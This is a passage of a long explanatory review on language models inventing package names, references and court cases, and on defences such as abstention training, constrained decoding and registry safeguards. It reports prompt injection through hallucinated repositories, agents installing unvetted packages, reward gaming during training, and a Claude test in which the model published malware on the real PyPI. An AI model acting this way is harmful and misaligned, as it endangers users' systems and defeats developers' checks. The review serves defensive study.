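$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{original}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r/\beta},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, 0.001 for the larger of their two models. Correct answers and abstentions get the same enormous boost, and wrong answers get none.

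Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, abstains 1% of the time and is wrong the other 69%. The ideal model would be right about 97% of the time and abstain the rest of the time. If the original model were never right, the ideal model would always abstain. Real training only partly achieves this ideal, and on new questions the model has to rely on its own signs of doubt.

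The training worked fairly well. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave wrong answers to 61% of short factual questions before training and 28% afterwards, averaged over two tests. On PopQA, a test of facts about both famous and obscure subjects, the trained model declined to answer 55% of questions. When it answered, it was right 40% of the time, up from 22%. When told to guess, it scored the same as before, so the training hadn't erased the facts.

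The model's biographies also became shorter. Before training, they contained 30 factual claims on average, of which 8.8 were correct. After training, they contained 13.6, of which 8.6 were correct. An answer loses the whole point if it contains a single contradiction, so the model can score higher by cutting doubtful claims. If each claim independently had a 95% chance of passing, an answer with 30 claims would pass 21% of the time and one with 14 claims 49%.

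Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for the share of its claims that the evidence supported. The model learned to add true but irrelevant statements and to replace details with safe generalities, and its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 54.7 to 42.2. With the all-or-nothing reward, the score fell only to 53.9. But the model also gamed this reward, by writing very short, uninformative answers, when the penalty on changes to the model was too weak. The researchers also had a rule to stop training if any general ability dropped by more than 10%, which helps explain why those abilities survived.

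This verifier is poorly suited to catching invented names because web pages rarely state that a particular paper or package doesn't exist. A fake reference therefore usually contradicts nothing and can get the full score. A registry lookup would catch the fake but miss a false description of a real paper, so a developer who wants to discourage both errors needs both checks.

How far abstention ranks below a correct answer also matters. Kalai and colleagues propose scoring "I don't know" above a wrong answer but below a right one, and stating the penalty for wrong answers so that the model can work out how sure it has to be. Chen and colleagues leave the balance between answering and abstaining to the original model's tendencies. Their approach is simpler, but it would do little to correct a model that abstained too readily before training.

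### From claims a program can check to claims it can't

Training against a registry would make a model more honest in a broad sense only if the model also became more careful about other claims, such as what a court decided or why a program failed. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a model against a registry, leave another copy alone, and compare them on claims that the registry can't verify but the researchers can. Spracklen and colleagues, the BOUND group and Goyal didn't make that comparison in their package and reference experiments. For claims that nobody can check, researchers could at best see whether a model's answers were consistent and its confidence was reasonable.

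The results from Chen and colleagues are some evidence that caution learned in training can carry over to other tasks. They trained a model on requests that people had made to chatbots, and it then abstained more on tests of short questions, including a multiple-choice science test. These tests included an instruction to answer "I don't know" if unsure, so the model may partly have become better at following that instruction. The verifier penalized only contradictions during training, but claims that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted also seem to have become rarer, since the number of incorrect or unsupported claims in a biography fell from about 21 to 5.

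Training a model to cite only real sources could plausibly make it more honest if it learns to act on the general signals of doubt that Obeso and colleagues found. Peng and colleagues report that FineRef's gains carried over to new subjects, but the model still had documents to cite for those subjects.

Other findings suggest that models learn something narrower. BOUND greatly reduced invented packages in lists of recommendations but barely reduced them in code, and Adaptive Unlearning was tested only on reworded versions of its training tasks. If the improvement doesn't carry over from a list of packages to a program that imports them, it seems unlikely to carry over to legal arguments. But these methods adjusted the probabilities of particular names, and rewarding a model for abstaining might generalize more widely.

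Training a model on one task can worsen its behaviour on others. Yin and colleagues found that training a model on school mathematics made it invent more tools, and Demir cites *AbstentionBench*, a study of twenty datasets in which training models to reason sometimes made them worse at abstaining. But when models were given documents to answer from, Sim and colleagues found that reasoning models were better at recognising questions the documents couldn't answer. It may be easier for a model to detect a missing answer in a document than a gap in its own memory. If rewarding answers in one subject can make a model overconfident in another, rewarding abstention might also make it more cautious elsewhere, but that would need to be tested separately.

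The rest of a model's training could also work against the registry check. When no automatic check exists, developers often have another language model rate the answer. Chen and colleagues tried this kind of reward, and the share of false claims in long answers rose from 62% to 65%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 10. A model trained with both rewards would lose points for inventing a package but very few for a confident mistake about how a real one works, so it could score well by getting names right even if it often got other facts wrong.

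## Checking names outside the model

A developer can also leave the model alone and have ordinary software check the names it writes.

### Blocking unlisted names as the model writes

PackMonitor stops a model from completing an install command with a name that isn't on a list. Liu and colleagues run it alongside the model, using a parser that reads each new token to track whether the model is writing prose, ordinary code or an install command. The program does nothing for most of an answer, but when a line in a code block begins with "pip install", a package name must come next, so it restricts the model's choices until the line ends.

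To do this, the program uses a map of which characters can follow each partial name, built in advance from PyPI's list (706,618 names at the time). A token usually contains several characters, so it also splits every token in the model's vocabulary into characters and works out which tokens the map allows.

Suppose the list contained only "tabula" and "tabula-py". After "tab", the model could write "ula" but not "let". After "tabula", it could add "-py" or end the name with a space. It couldn't stop at "tabula-", because no listed package has that name.

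The program sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the others. If $p(v)$ is the model's own probability for token $v$, and $A$ is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of an allowed token is

$$p'(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)}.$$

If the model gave 98% of the probability to forbidden tokens, 1.5% to one allowed token and 0.5% to another, the two allowed tokens would rise to 75% and 25%. A continuation that the model had considered very unlikely can therefore become the most likely one.

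Liu and colleagues tested five open models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters on prompts that another model wrote to draw out invented packages. The models invented 3% to 8% of the packages they named without PackMonitor and none with it. A working program should achieve this, since it only lets through names from the list. When the models instead checked their own answers, 2% to 8% of the packages were still invented.

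Converting PyPI's list into the map takes about four seconds, so the program does it once and reloads a saved copy in under a tenth of a second. With the saved copy, answers took 7% to 28% longer to generate on average. Liu and colleagues put the added delay at 0.05 to 0.3 seconds, but they measured 0.58 seconds for CodeLlama, a coding model from Meta. CodeLlama also named about 50% more packages with PackMonitor running, so longer answers may explain its larger delay.

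The claim of zero inventions covers only names that follow "pip install" in a code block. A model can still invent a package in an import line or in a sentence of advice. The models' HumanEval scores didn't change, but those problems ask for short functions, so the program would rarely have had an install command to act on.

Liu and colleagues also did not measure how often the model ended up with the package the user needed. For example, PackMonitor would allow either tabula-py, which extracts tables from PDF files, or tabula, which does something else.

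### Real names, wrong packages

A program can also check whether a listed package looks genuine. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) describes one built for coding models that people can run on their own computers. It collects names from import lines and install commands and looks each one up on PyPI. If PyPI has no such package, the program treats the name as invented. Otherwise, a classifier estimates whether the package is genuine from ten features, including the length of the name, its similarity to popular packages, and whether the package's PyPI record links to the code-hosting site GitHub.

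They tried it on 300 prompts, about a third of which they had written to tempt the model into inventing something. The program raised 179 flags. About half were for names that weren't on PyPI. The other 90 were for names that PyPI did list, so a simple lookup would have passed them. Raj and Sahu describe these as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

Many of those 90 flags may be false alarms, though. The name "pil" accounts for 36 of them, and "import PIL" is the correct way to load Pillow. The program has a table of import names, but uses it only when PyPI has no package with that name. PyPI has a package called pil, so the classifier assessed that package instead of Pillow. The names faiss, tabula, haystack, camelot and skimage are also correct in import lines, and these six names make up 54 of the 90 flags. In an install command they would usually be mistakes. Raj and Sahu don't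 report how many flags came from import lines and how many from install commands, and they acknowledge that they didn't check every flagged package by hand.

Limiting the table made sense because if the program trusted every familiar import name, an attacker could register a package under one and get it past the classifier. But the classifier itself offers little protection. A handwritten rule using only the number of maintainers and the GitHub link did just as well, and an attacker can easily add a link, which a new but genuine package may lack.

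The packages behind some of these names aren't the ones users want. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up pil, faiss, tabula and haystack on PyPI on 2 September and found a package for each. (Slopsquatting means registering a malicious package under a name that models tend to invent.) The tabula package formats tables as plain text. The haystack package searches the memory of running programs, but someone who asks a model for Haystack probably wants haystack-ai, a framework for building applications on language models.

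A check that a package exists can approve the wrong package, as tabula, haystack and faiss show. But these packages had their last releases in 2012, 2017 and 2019, well before coding assistants became common, so they are little evidence of how many invented names attackers have taken. Schipper therefore goes too far in concluding that checking whether a package exists misses half the attack.

Schipper also looked up 34 package names that coding assistants had proposed on one computer in August 2026. The only one missing from the registries was Schipper's own unpublished package. An early version of the script had collected some ordinary words from the assistants' prose, including "both" and "installation", and these were also the names of real packages. Raj and Sahu's first version instead treated stray words as invented packages and gave up on 55 of 70 prompts. After they improved how it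 collected names and added the table, it gave up on 86 of 300. The two sets of prompts only partly overlapped, but much of a checker's accuracy evidently depends on working out which words are package names.

### Trying again after a rejection

Spracklen and colleagues object that a model may invent another name when a filter rejects its first answer. Raj and Sahu's results support this objection. Their main model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, produced a flagged name on its first attempt at 114 of the 300 prompts. A second attempt, with more randomness, fixed 28 of these. The program sent the rest to a 70-billion-parameter Llama, which fixed 14 of the 85 it attempted. That left 72 prompts without an answer that passed the filter.

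If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the second would have fixed about 71 of the 114. It fixed far fewer, presumably because some prompts are harder than others and models tend to repeat their inventions. Some of the repeated failures may also have been correct import lines that the program kept rejecting. Raj and Sahu suggest that a model from another company would make a better fallback, but they didn't test one.

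Still, the objection is less serious if the program checks every new answer. A repeated invention then leaves the user with a warning or no answer, which is inconvenient but safe. A bad name that passes the check is a harder problem. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 60% of a model's answers are fine, 38% contain an unregistered invention, and 2% contain a name that an attacker has registered. If the program retries until an answer passes, 2 in 62 accepted answers, or about 3%, will contain the attacker's name. If it refuses after the first failure, the attacker's name will reach the user in only 2% of requests.

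Retrying works better when the model chooses from a short list. Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, describes how academic search tools typically do this. The tool retrieves real papers and gives each a label, and the model cites the labels. A script then checks that every label in the answer belongs to a retrieved paper, and reruns the model if one doesn't. The model doesn't have to produce titles from memory, so a second attempt has a good chance of succeeding.

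Tay took 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, and ran them through a public reference checker. It found confident matches for 93 and marked seven as suspicious, but all seven were real works with faulty details. This small test suggests that such tools rarely invent papers. It is also another example of a checker whose flags were all false alarms.

### Safeguards at the registry

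A registry can stop an attacker from taking an invented name. PyPI's *Common questions* lists four reasons why PyPI may refuse a new project's name. The name may match a module that comes with Python, look too much like an existing project's name, belong to someone who hasn't published anything under it, or be prohibited by the administrators. They prohibit "requirements.txt", for example, because people who leave out part of a common install command accidentally ask pip for a package with that name.

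These rules prevent some invented names from being registered. In April 2026 Churilov sent PyPI's security team more than 100 Python names that all five models in the study appeared to have invented. The team replied that its rules left 41 of them open to registration, but didn't say which. Socket, a security company, judged that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 JavaScript names. Churilov later removed some names from the list as false alarms and hasn't repeated the assessment.

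Some volunteers have tried to get ahead of attackers by reserving package names that models are likely to invent. In the forum thread *Slopsquatting for the common good*, one volunteer described reserving names that begin with "mcp-". Someone who had tried the same approach replied that it broke PyPI's rules and recommended asking the administrators to prohibit the names instead. A prohibited name stays empty without upkeep, but the administrators may have to release it if a genuine project wants it later.

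PyPI doesn't review packages before publication, but it removes malicious ones. According to PyPI (2025), its software now flags suspected imitations of existing names when someone creates a project, and its staff handled 92% of that year's malware reports within 24 hours of receiving them. PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) describes a spam campaign that published 1,525 projects containing no code. The administrators learned of it more than a week after the uploads began, when a user reported that a model had recommended a project that didn't exist. They removed the projects and blocked new accounts from that email provider.

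### Waiting periods in package managers

Package managers can also block releases published too recently. Willison lists seven that added such a setting between September 2025 and February 2026, including pip and npm. The idea is that someone will probably discover a malicious release before the waiting period ends.

Few users may benefit unless the setting is on by default. pnpm, an alternative to npm for JavaScript packages, has a default wait of one day, according to its *Mitigating supply chain attacks*. npm has a similar setting, but it is off unless the user chooses a number of days. For Python, pipx's *Dependency cooldown* shows how to make pipx, a tool for installing Python programs, ignore anything uploaded in the past week.

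A waiting period works well against attacks on popular packages, because a bad release reaches many people who might notice it. A package under an invented name may have hardly any users, so it may be weeks before anyone reports it. The period also starts at publication, so it would not stop an old package such as tabula, or an attacker who registers a name and waits.

Another pnpm default may help more. A package's installation scripts don't run unless the user has approved them, so installing the wrong package is less likely to run an attacker's code immediately. The code could still run when the user's program loads the package.

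### References in papers

The site arXiv leaves most of the checking to authors and punishes those who don't do it. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, explained the policy on X in May 2026. According to Research Information, he reminded authors that everyone who signs a paper is fully responsible for its contents, however they produced them. Authors now risk a one-year suspension if a paper contains clear evidence, such as an invented reference, that they didn't check a model's output.

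arXiv finds these papers through a detection program that flags suspicious submissions for moderators to review, and through reader complaints about papers that got through (CERN Courier, 2026). Suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence", so a failed database search shouldn't be enough by itself. This is sensible because checkers often raise false alarms.

When the year ends, authors can ask to return. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told the magazine that in some cases they must first submit papers, typically three, that have passed peer review elsewhere. All co-authors normally share responsibility, unless someone added their names without permission. arXiv expects a scientific collaboration with thousands of members to identify and discipline the person who posted the paper.

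ArXiv's ban may be hard to enforce. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts support the ban but doubt that arXiv can police it at scale. Zhao and colleagues estimated that most invented references got past arXiv's moderators before the ban was announced. Sigurðsson says detection tools soon go out of date as models improve and authors adapt. The policy could still work as a deterrent, because looking up a reference is a small burden compared with losing access to arXiv for a year.

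Conferences can reject a paper with invented references before review, as the organisers of ICLR 2026 did. This penalty affects one paper instead of a year's work. Journals and book publishers may find invented references only after publication. Tay cites a machine-learning book that Springer Nature retracted because it couldn't verify 25 of the 46 references.

Authors can check their own references without waiting for any of these institutions. Tay lists several free checkers, including CheckIfExist (which Goyal adapted for training) and some that run on the author's own computer. They mostly compare a reference list with the same open databases, so they share those databases' gaps.

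### Citations in court

Lawyers are responsible for checking their own citations, but opposing counsel and judges often do it for them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge ordered the lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000.

If CourtListener's free search doesn't find a case, the case may still exist, so an American lawyer has to try a commercial database too. This is a problem for lawyers who can't afford one.

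### Compared with training

Neither approach covers everything. PackMonitor checks one kind of install command. A program that checks finished answers can include import lines if it knows which packages they refer to, but Churilov's script didn't collect names from requirements files or from the commands of several other package managers. Training changes the model itself, so it could reduce inventions wherever they appear, but BOUND's improvement was much smaller in code than in lists of recommended packages. Many outside checks work with any model, whereas PackMonitor needs access to the model's token probabilities, and training needs access to its weights.

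Training adds no delay once the model is in use. PackMonitor's delay is short enough that few people would notice it, but rejecting an answer means waiting for the model to generate a new one. Even asking DeepSeek-Coder to review and correct its own answers nearly doubled its average time, from 2.0 to 3.8 seconds.

An outside check can use the current list of packages, while a trained model reflects the list its developers trained it on. If PyPI removes a malicious package this morning, an outside check can reject its name this afternoon, but a model that learned to recommend the package will keep recommending it until someone retrains the model. But a check against the live registry will also accept a package that an attacker registered an hour ago, while a model trained on an older list may have learned to avoid the name. PyPI also lets anyone register the name of a deleted project, so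 a name that was safe when developers saved the list may later belong to someone else.

Using a checker differs most from training the model when the checker isn't running. Without PackMonitor, DeepSeek-Coder would go back to inventing about 8% of the packages it names on the test prompts, whereas a model trained with Adaptive Unlearning keeps its lower, though nonzero, rate. Safeguards in the package manager don't depend on the model, so pnpm's waiting period still applies to a command that someone copies from a chat window.

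## Attacks through invented packages, and the harm from other inventions

Unlike a false birthday, an invented package can become real, because anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, as Churilov notes. If someone publishes a package under an invented name that appears in models' install commands, those commands will start to work. A lookup that previously exposed the invention will then find a package, which is also what makes oracle poisoning possible.

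In April 2025 Seth Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, suggested the name *slopsquatting* for attacks that exploit invented packages. "Slop" is slang for careless AI output, and squatting means taking a name because someone else is likely to want it.

Two older attacks also exploit confusion over names. In typosquatting, the attacker registers a name one or two characters away from a popular package's name and waits for someone to mistype it. In dependency confusion, which the security researcher Alex Birsan made public in 2021, the attacker publishes a package on a public registry under the same name as a company's private package, and the company's package manager fetches the attacker's package instead.

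Someone who mistypes a name they know may notice the mistake, but checking the spelling doesn't help someone who has correctly copied an invented name. Configuring the package manager better can fix dependency confusion, but it wouldn't fix this problem because there is usually no genuine package with the invented name.

The attacks do overlap, because about half of the names that all five of Churilov's models invented are one character away from a real package's name. Malware meant for people who mistype a name could therefore also reach people who follow a model's advice, and victims might never know whether they had mistyped a name or been given a wrong one.

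### How often anyone takes the names

The best evidence on this comes from the accidental publication of the names that all five models had invented. Churilov sent the list privately to PyPI's security team and Socket, then put it in a public code repository by mistake the next day, in April 2026. It stayed public until 7 November, and someone else's copy is still online. Churilov could therefore compare names that an attacker might have read with names that nobody had published.

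Churilov wrote down the comparison and the statistical test before checking the registries. The main comparison was between the published names and unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented. Churilov included only names that had a counterpart of similar length and frequency in the other group.

| Invented names | Number | Registered within about six months |
|---|---|---|
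| Published, main comparison | 87 | 0 |
| Unpublished, main comparison | 101 | 2 |
| All published names | 104 | 1 |
| All unpublished names | 2,178 | 24 |

Publishing the list had no detectable effect, but the test could reliably detect only a very large one, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. If publication had doubled the usual rate of 1.1%, the chance of finding no registrations among 87 names would be about one in seven. The list may also have had few readers, since people downloaded the archived copy only 20 times. Based on what PyPI and Socket told Churilov, outsiders could register at most 53 of the 104 names. The result is good evidence against a rush to claim published names, but weak evidence against a modest effect.

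Overall, 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%) had become registered packages within about six months. One was an npm package that carried malware, which npm later removed. Two were empty, and the publisher of one said it was reserving the name. Churilov didn't inspect the other 22, so we don't know how many are dangerous. Some are probably ordinary projects, because developers may choose the same plausible names that models invent.

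The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before Churilov ran the tests, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. This doesn't show that the attackers were targeting users of language models. They may have chosen the names to catch typing mistakes, and a model could have generated the same names independently or reproduced them from its training data.

Churilov calls these names natural targets because models keep suggesting them after the registries have removed the malware. That seems right for PyPI, where the packages are gone, but less so for npm, which has put its own placeholder under each of the 13 names. Socket judged that another name with such a placeholder could not be exploited.

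### Demonstrations with harmless packages

Researchers, not criminals, registered the names in most of the well-known cases. The security researcher Bar Lanyado put an empty package on PyPI under a name that models had invented. According to the developer site DZone, it had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and Alibaba had copied the wrong install command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

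The 30,000 downloads don't represent 30,000 people, because automated mirrors and security scanners also download new packages. Alibaba's mistake is better evidence of the danger, because people who had never used a model could copy the command from the company's instructions.

*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes a similar case, involving an invented npm package called react-codeshift. Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026 to keep it from attackers. It blends the names of two real tools for updating code, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen traced it to 47 "agent skills", which are text files with instructions for an AI agent on how to do a particular job. Someone had generated them with a language model and added them to a public repository in October 2025. At least two included an instruction to run react-codeshift.

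By the time Eriksen registered the name, 237 repositories contained it. About 100 were direct copies of the original, one user had put it into more than 30 projects, and someone had translated the file into Japanese. (DZone reports that the name spread to the 237 repositories after Eriksen registered it, but Eriksen says it was already there.) None of the repositories was a major project, and nobody was harmed.

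The package had about 74 downloads on the first day and then one to four a day. Eriksen says that placeholder packages normally get 60 to 100 downloads on the first day and none afterwards, and concludes that the later downloads came from agents following the skill. That is plausible, but they could also have come from people who copied the command. The numbers are very small for a name that appeared in so many places.

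*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, July 2026) extended the idea to code repositories and skills under the name "HalluSquatting". The address of a GitHub repository includes its owner's name, which users often leave out when they ask an assistant to fetch a project. The model then has to fill in the owner, and it may guess wrong if the project became popular after its training. Models gave invented addresses in up to 85% of requests to copy a repository and invented names in up to 100% of requests to install a skill.

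Text in the wrong repository can compromise an assistant even if it never runs the code there, because it may treat the text as instructions. Spira and colleagues planted such text and tested several products. Coding assistants carried out the planted instructions in 20% to 65% of trials, depending on the product and the task. General-purpose assistants did so in 40% to 100%.

These success rates are high, but each comes from only 10 or 20 trials. The researchers also chose recent, popular projects, which suited the attack because users ask for them often and models know little about them. They argue that criminals could use the method to build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. SecurityWeek's *‘HalluSquatting’ Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* explains that the botnet's size would depend on how often assistants invent the name the attacker chose. The researchers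 told the affected companies before publishing and withheld details that an attacker could reuse.

### When the name comes from a document

A widely reported experiment from August 2026 looks similar but mostly wasn't about inventions. Many companies put a file called llms.txt on their websites to help AI agents navigate them. According to *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026), researchers at an Israeli startup collected 8,265 of these files from the sites of large companies and defence contractors. They found 120, each on a different site, that pointed to unregistered packages or web domains.

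The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that reported back whenever a machine ran them. The first report came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The agents that had installed the packages included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

According to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, a company's file might point to an unregistered name because the company renamed or abandoned the package, someone made a copying mistake, or a model wrote the file and invented the name. Neither account breaks down the 120 by cause. One of the researchers said the typical danger is a harmless instruction in genuine documentation that becomes dangerous when someone else claims the name.

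An agent that follows such an instruction hasn't invented anything, so training it not to invent packages wouldn't help. But the experiment shows agents installing unfamiliar packages inside large companies, which slopsquatting also requires. In the react-codeshift case, a model needed to invent the name only once, and other agents could then read it in a file, just as they read these instructions.

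A model has also registered a missing name itself, in a test by Anthropic that the security company Sophos describes. The name again came from a document, which Claude found and which told developers to install a Python package that wasn't on PyPI. Claude opened an account and published malware under that name, intending it for the test environment. But it published the malware on the real PyPI, where it stayed for about an hour, and 15 systems outside the test downloaded it. One was a security company's scanner that routinely installs new packages to examine them.

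### Attacks that may have used invented names

It is harder to show that criminals have deliberately exploited models' inventions. The best-known suspected case is PhantomRaven, a group of 126 npm packages that Koi Security described in October 2025. Together they had been downloaded more than 86,000 times. The packages looked empty, but installing one made npm fetch a hidden program from an outside server, and that program collected information about the developer and their computer.

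Koi calls this slopsquatting because many of the names look like real package names with a prefix missing, a mistake it thinks a model could make. A person could easily make the same mistake, and Koi doesn't show a model producing any of the names. Koi also says it found victims who had installed the packages on an AI's recommendation, but gives no evidence of the recommendations.

PhantomRaven may not have been an attack. In *The Return of PhantomRaven*, Misal and Raj (2026) identified 88 more packages from the same source. The person behind them then told Endor Labs, where Misal and Raj work, that the packages were research, meant to show companies their weaknesses and perhaps earn rewards for reporting them. Misal and Raj found no sign that the program had taken passwords or other secrets, although Koi had described it as stealing credentials.

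They still had good reasons to be suspicious. The packages didn't mention any research, collected much more data than a demonstration needed, and came from more than 50 disposable accounts. A developer whose email address and computer details went to a stranger's server might reasonably see little difference between this and an attack.

Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, reports that attackers published nearly 800 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours in August 2026. The packages installed programs that stole data and controlled the victim's computer remotely. The malware started when a project imported the package, so blocking installation scripts, as pnpm does by default, wouldn't have stopped it. Loupia links the campaign to AI because the packages had plausible names, like those AI invents. But attackers would choose plausible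 names anyway to get people to install their packages.

The strongest evidence that attackers and models arrive at the same names concerns web addresses. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, asked two models for addresses connected with 913 well-known brands. Their answers contained 2.1 million different addresses and about 250,000 unregistered domains. Unit 42 then watched whether anyone registered those domains.

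In March 2026 the models produced a domain that seemed to belong to a postal service's online marketplace. Someone registered it 23 days later and used it to collect shoppers' payment details. Another domain was registered 51 days after the models produced it, and the site offered a malicious Android app that imitated a postal service's own.

They don't show that the attackers got the idea from a model. Phishers have long registered names that combine a brand with an obvious word, and a model asked for a bank's business portal will probably produce the same kind of name. Unit 42's data include a fake banking domain that an attacker registered 11 months before the models produced it. Unit 42 was watching 250,000 domains, so phishers were likely to register some of them by coincidence. The victims may also have reached the sites through ordinary phishing messages, and Unit 42 doesn't identify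 anyone who got there from a model's answer.

None of these cases documents the whole sequence, in which a model invents a name, an attacker registers it for that reason, and someone is harmed after installing it on a model's advice. This gap is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because victims seldom record where they got a package name and attackers have no reason to explain why they chose it. Still, without a fully documented case, the argument for treating slopsquatting as a serious threat depends mainly on what attackers could do.

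### Invented cases in court

The harm from invented court cases is much better documented, because judges describe it in their rulings. Courts have imposed much heavier penalties than the $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a retired judge appointed by the court to manage part of the dispute ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines weren't deterring lawyers and removed three of them from the case. A law firm reports that invented citations in another case led to dismissal and about $100,000 in penalties.

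Invented cases do harm beyond the fines, because opponents and judges have to search for cases that don't exist. The judge in *Lacey* found the lawyers' argument interesting enough to look up the authorities it cited, and wrote that the invented ones had nearly ended up in an order.

In Georgia, the trial judge in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025) signed an order in a divorce case that relied on invented court decisions, and the wife had to appeal to get it set aside. The Mississippi case that moved to a new judge because of fabricated parties is one of the few documented cases of harm from invented people.

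A lawyer who cites an invented case takes a large personal risk for very little benefit, because in a contested lawsuit the other side has every reason to look the case up and will probably discover that it doesn't exist. Detection is less likely when the other side has no lawyer, or when a judge signs a draft order without checking it.

### Invented papers that gain citations

Readers who look for an invented paper mostly lose time. Librarians may lose more, because they have to decide when to stop looking. Staff at the Library of Virginia told *Scientific American* in 2025 that about 15% of their emailed reference questions seemed to come from chatbots, and that some asked for records that don't exist. An archive may hold the only copy of a real document, so failing to find a document in other catalogues is only weak evidence that it was invented. Xu and colleagues found in their audit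 that checking published papers is slow too.

An invented paper can also look real without any attacker. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other works' reference lists. If several authors cite the same invented paper, it may get an entry and a citation count, which the next person to search for it will see. Ben Williamson, who studies education at the University of Edinburgh, discovered in 2025 that a paper he had never written had dozens of citations on Google Scholar.

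This can happen without AI. The publisher Elsevier used a made-up reference, "The art of writing a scientific article", as an example in its instructions for authors, and it collected hundreds of citations before chatbots were common. Many authors had probably left it in the template. Language models make such references easier to produce and can give several authors the same one.

The result resembles slopsquatting in that some lookups, including the one Zhao and colleagues used, no longer detect the invention once enough people have acted on it. But while a slopsquatted package contains real files, a citation count doesn't create a paper that anyone can read, so a verifier that requires the text or a publisher's record would still catch the invented paper.

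Invented events can also harm businesses. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 because an AI summary in its search results included a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River. Wolf River says that customers cancelled contracts after reading the claim. Customers could have searched court records to find out whether the lawsuit existed, but a worried customer is more likely to choose another company.

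### Whether inventions are the least dangerous errors

Willison's claim that inventions are the least dangerous coding errors holds up well for invented functions, which an attacker can't simply register. For packages, whether it holds depends on how often an invented name leads to something harmful.

Churilov's figures allow a rough estimate of how often a package named by a model would lead to malware, assuming that 4% of the packages it names are invented and that every invented name is equally common. If only the one confirmed case among the 2,282 names contained malware, the rate would be about one package mention in 57,000. If all 22 uninspected packages were malicious too, it would be about one in 2,500. The true rate is probably much nearer the first figure, though attackers would raise it by choosing names that models repeat often.

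That is a small risk for a programmer who reads each suggestion and installs a few new packages a month. Subtle bugs are surely more common and may well do more damage over a year. Willison's ranking is therefore reasonable for most supervised work, as long as the programmer doesn't take a successful installation as proof that the package is the right one.

The comparison is closer for agents. An agent that gets an error message can often correct an invented name without help, which supports Willison's view. But it may also install far more packages than a person would, and nobody may check the names. Eriksen points out that npm's tool for running packages asks for permission before it downloads a new one, and that an agent will agree. Many people would too, but a person might first wonder where the package came from.

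The damage depends on what the agent can reach. Malware may achieve nothing in an isolated environment with no passwords and little network access, but on a developer's own computer it could steal the credentials for a whole company's software. A subtle bug can be as serious, but it normally has to get through testing and into use first, whereas a malicious package can do its damage during installation.

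Willison's ranking doesn't apply well to citations, as he recognised when he contrasted code with prose. An invented case may harm an opponent or a client who never saw the chatbot's answer. Nobody knows whether invented cases do more harm in total than misdescribed real ones, because courts can count only the errors that someone notices, and people notice invented cases more easily.
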